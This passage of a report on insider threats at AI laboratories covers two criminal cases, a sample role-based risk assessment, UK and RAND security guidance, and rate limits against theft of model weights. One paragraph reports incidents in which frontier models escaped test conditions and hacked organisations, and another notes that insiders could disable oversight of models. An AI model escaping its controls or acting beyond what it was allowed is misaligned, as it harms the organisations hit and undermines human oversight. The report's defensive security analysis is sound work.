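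In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He thought the evidence suggested only that Ding came to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood. Ding's sentence was a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

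This was theft of information under NPSA's categories. Ding counts as incentivised on the spectrum of intent because he acted mainly for personal benefit. He had worked at Google for three years before the thefts began, so he does not look like a seeded insider.

NPSA's recommended review of a leaver's previous 30 days would have missed every upload, because Ding had stopped uploading more than seven months before he resigned. Blocking transfers to personal cloud accounts would have been more useful, though difficult for a company that sells cloud accounts. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still kept uploading for almost a year, and a more careful thief might have continued for longer.

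The other case has not reached trial. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had hidden the device in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement, adds that he allegedly left a bag containing a similar device in another room and used a workplace productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

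Prosecutors charged Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI dismissed him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

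Whether a foreign state was involved is in dispute. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought October flights to Saudi Arabia for Alfozan's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. But in November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

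If the allegation is true, a deliberate insider tried to steal information. The allegation does not establish whether he wanted money, was under pressure, acted on his own initiative or joined OpenAI for this purpose, so it is too early to assign him to a narrower type of insider.

The allegation is still useful for security planning because it involves a building pass rather than a computer permission. A review of computer accounts would have shown that an ordinary engineer had no access to executives' discussions.

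Both men were foreign nationals working in the US, but this is weak evidence about whom to distrust. If half of a laboratory's engineers come from abroad, two engineers picked at random will both be foreign about a quarter of the time. The FBI also treats protecting American AI as one of its highest counterintelligence priorities, so cases with a possible foreign link are probably more likely to reach court.

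### A role assessment for a laboratory of 300 people

After Alfozan's arrest, researchers argued that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*). NPSA's role-based method can help a laboratory decide which controls to apply, and to whom.

Suppose a London laboratory employs 300 people and trains its own language model. About 120 researchers and engineers can access the weights of its next model, mostly because nobody has removed their permissions from earlier projects. An agency supplies contractors who read samples of users' conversations and grade the model's answers. In this invented assessment, the laboratory scores every event separately for each job. Each cell gives likelihood, then impact, both from 1 to 5.

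| Event | Researcher with access to weights | Infrastructure engineer | Contractor who labels data | Executive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the new model's weights | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| Passing on a training method | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Leaking users' conversations | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| Sabotaging a training run | 2 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 4 |
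| Exposing a confidential meeting | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

The infrastructure engineer has a likelihood of 3 for four of the five events, more than any other role. Engineers who run the servers can copy the weights, delete a training run and its backups, and perhaps alter the logs afterwards. Researchers score highest for training methods because they need to know the methods to do their jobs.

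A technically minded laboratory would probably overlook the contractor and the assistant. The contractor never sees the weights but reads what users typed. A dishonest contractor could also submit false grades to make the model behave badly, though the impact is low if several people grade each answer. The assistant has no technical access but manages the executives' calendars, prepares board papers and arranges for visitors to come in.

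| Job and event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher copies weights | Run the model through an internal service that returns answers but not files | 3 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| Researcher passes on a method | Share each method only with the team that uses it | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Engineer copies weights | Require a second engineer's approval for any export, and send the logs to another team | 3 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
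| Contractor leaks conversations | Remove names and contact details first, and block downloads | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Assistant exposes a meeting | Release board papers shortly before each meeting, and have security staff check the room | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 |

The internal service makes the largest difference. Most researchers need to use the model but don't need a copy of it, and those who study the weights directly can work on servers that block exports. This reduces the number of people who can copy the files from 120 to eight. If each person with access had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%, with 120 people and about 0.8% with eight. The real improvement would be smaller, because an outsider who wanted the weights would concentrate on the eight people with access. Those eight people should therefore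 get the most thorough screening and the most support.

The exercise also shifts the laboratory's main concern from the weights to the risk that a researcher passes on a training method. That is the most likely serious loss, and technical controls can do little to prevent it. The laboratory would also move some of its screening budget to the assistant and the contractors, who might otherwise have had only the minimum checks.

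Requiring a second engineer's approval is already standard industry advice. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on basic security that critical tasks require at least two administrators, partly because this also catches honest mistakes. It recommends dividing tasks between teams for a similar reason. In the imagined laboratory, an engineer who can start an export should not also be able to delete the record of it.

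Internal AI tools can undo this work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show people material they don't have permission to see. A laboratory that restricts a method to one team therefore also has to restrict what its assistants can search, whether or not it treats AI systems as possible insiders, as Martin and Mercer do.

### What UK bodies have told developers

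NPSA's Secure Innovation programme gives security advice to technology start-ups. According to NPSA, MI5 head Ken McCallum and his counterparts from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) launched five shared principles in San Francisco in October 2023. The principles are to know the threats and to secure the company's business environment, products, partnerships and growth. The advice suits a small AI firm, but it covers every kind of technology company, so the firm has to work out for itself that its "products" include its model weights.

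The government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, sets out 13 principles. Under the code, developers should, among other things, identify, track and protect assets such as models and training data, and control access to them. The code is mainly about securing systems, but it fits well with NPSA's method. A laboratory can use the code to list its assets and the role assessment to decide who should have access to each one.

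The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models. Its first public overview of trends draws on two years of testing and covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). A developer can use such results to help score impact in a role assessment, because the theft of a model is more serious if the model can plan a cyberattack.

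People who test a model before its release are also insiders under NPSA's definition, because the developer has authorised their access. The developer should therefore include outside testers in its assessment. RUSI (2026) has published a matrix that matches kinds of outside access to frontier models with the risks they bring.

The NCSC has focused on how models behave. In August 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test conditions and hacked organisations. He called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). In an open letter in April 2026, the UK government had told business leaders in general to plan for a rapid rise in what frontier models can do. Neither statement was about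 a developer's own staff, but real-time oversight of a model depends on people, so roles that let an insider switch off that oversight belong near the top of the role assessment.

### RAND's levels and what laboratories publish

In 2024 RAND published a report on protecting model weights, which defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs who spend up to $1,000, and level 5 should stop the most important operations of the most capable states, which may spend $1 billion. Level 3 is the first meant to stop insiders, along with organised cybercriminals. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to training methods in 2026.

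| Level | Attacker | Main personnel measures that the 2026 study adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Security training, exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Screening of new hires, spot checks and software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Leading states, in most of their operations | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays, rotation of duties and review of publications |
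| 5 | The most capable states, in their most important operations | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work on protected methods and living quarters on site |

RAND's levels indicate whom the programme might stop, which NPSA's maturity model does not. But RAND's order of measures is a poor guide for a UK employer, because NPSA starts with screening, while the 2026 study adds screening of new hires only at level 3. The basic checks are quick, so a British laboratory has no reason to delay them until then.

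The levels are also based on judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 people through a workshop and worksheets, and interviewed eight experts. Of the 20, three had expertise in human intelligence attacks, such as bribery and planted job applicants, and only one had expertise in AI research. Participants largely agreed on the first two levels and on the view that insiders were a primary risk, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity.

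Some of the level 4 measures would add little cost. Compulsory holidays, for example, help because a colleague who covers the work may notice something odd. British employees are already entitled to 5.6 weeks of paid leave a year, so the laboratory mainly has to ensure that someone else does their work while they are away. On-site living quarters, however, would be expensive in central London.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help. Someone would also have to check that developers had adopted them. RAND has described several options, including government-enforced standards, an industry body that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government support. The UK's current advice to developers is closest to self-regulation.

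Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels in its commitments. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly level 2 security for some dangerous capabilities, rising to level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. RAND would not expect level 2 security to stop a determined insider.

Anthropic was more explicit about that limit. When it tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to weights and restricted how fast data could leave the systems that held them. But it did not claim to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning roughly those who had or could obtain lasting access to systems that process weights. In the imagined laboratory, those are the engineers and the eight people who can still copy the files. Anthropic openly acknowledged how hard the problem is by excluding them, though both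 companies have since revised their policies.

### Where the model fits badly

AI laboratories recruit worldwide, so many of their applicants have spent years abroad that are hard to check. A laboratory that rejected them all would lose many of its best candidates. NPSA's alternative is to hire the person under restrictions. This suits a laboratory better than it suits most employers, because a new researcher can do useful work through the internal service from the first day and learn the most sensitive methods later.

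A private laboratory also has no right to national security vetting for its staff. Even when a post qualifies, recent arrivals often lack the years of UK residence that clearance normally requires. Vetting includes a check against MI5's records, which no private screening company can offer. The laboratory can limit the damage an insider could do by dividing its secrets between teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want level 4 security to prevent any single insider, even one planted by a foreign state, from reaching a complete set of training methods, though they accept that such people would remain difficult to detect.

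Researchers expect to publish and discuss their work, and many choose an employer partly for that freedom. Advice written for secret government work can seem absurd to them. A laboratory could reasonably keep a short list of protected methods, tell researchers before a project starts whether it involves any of them, and promise a quick decision on each paper. Everything else could stay open. A vague instruction to be careful is worse than either openness or secrecy, because the experts RAND consulted worried a great deal about people accidentally revealing information in casual conversations and conference talks.

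Staff who leave for a rival can lawfully take their knowledge with them, unless they also take documents or disclose trade secrets. An employer can ask for garden leave, which is a notice period spent at home on pay. British courts will enforce a ban on joining competitors only if it is no wider than reasonably necessary. A delay is more useful in AI than in most industries because knowledge dates quickly. At the historical rate of improvement, everyone else would need about 40% less computing power to achieve the same results after six months, so a departing researcher's secret would have lost much of its value. But the laboratory may have to pay the researcher's full salary for those six months, and it cannot do this for everyone.

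American ownership causes problems that a British security manager may be unable to solve. If engineers in California can open the same weights, a role assessment of the London office covers only some of the insiders. US export controls can also treat showing certain technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. A London subsidiary that excluded staff by nationality on its parent's orders could break British equality law. The parent could instead keep the controlled material in the US or apply for a licence. The parent and subsidiary also need one list of everyone with access to the weights, and one person responsible for keeping it correct.

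The last difficulty is that an insider can make complete copies of the laboratory's assets. A water company notices if someone sabotages a pump, but a laboratory may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because the originals are still on the server. Investigators may later identify the thief from logs, but they cannot make the weights secret again, so prevention matters more here than it does for most employers.

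Model weights are large files, so limiting outgoing data makes them slower to steal. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte, which someone could send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing data from the servers holding the weights to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, giving a reviewer time to notice and stop it. The limit would not stop someone from sending out a training method that fits on one page, or an engineer from walking out with a disk, so the laboratory still needs locked server racks and someone at the door of the data centre.
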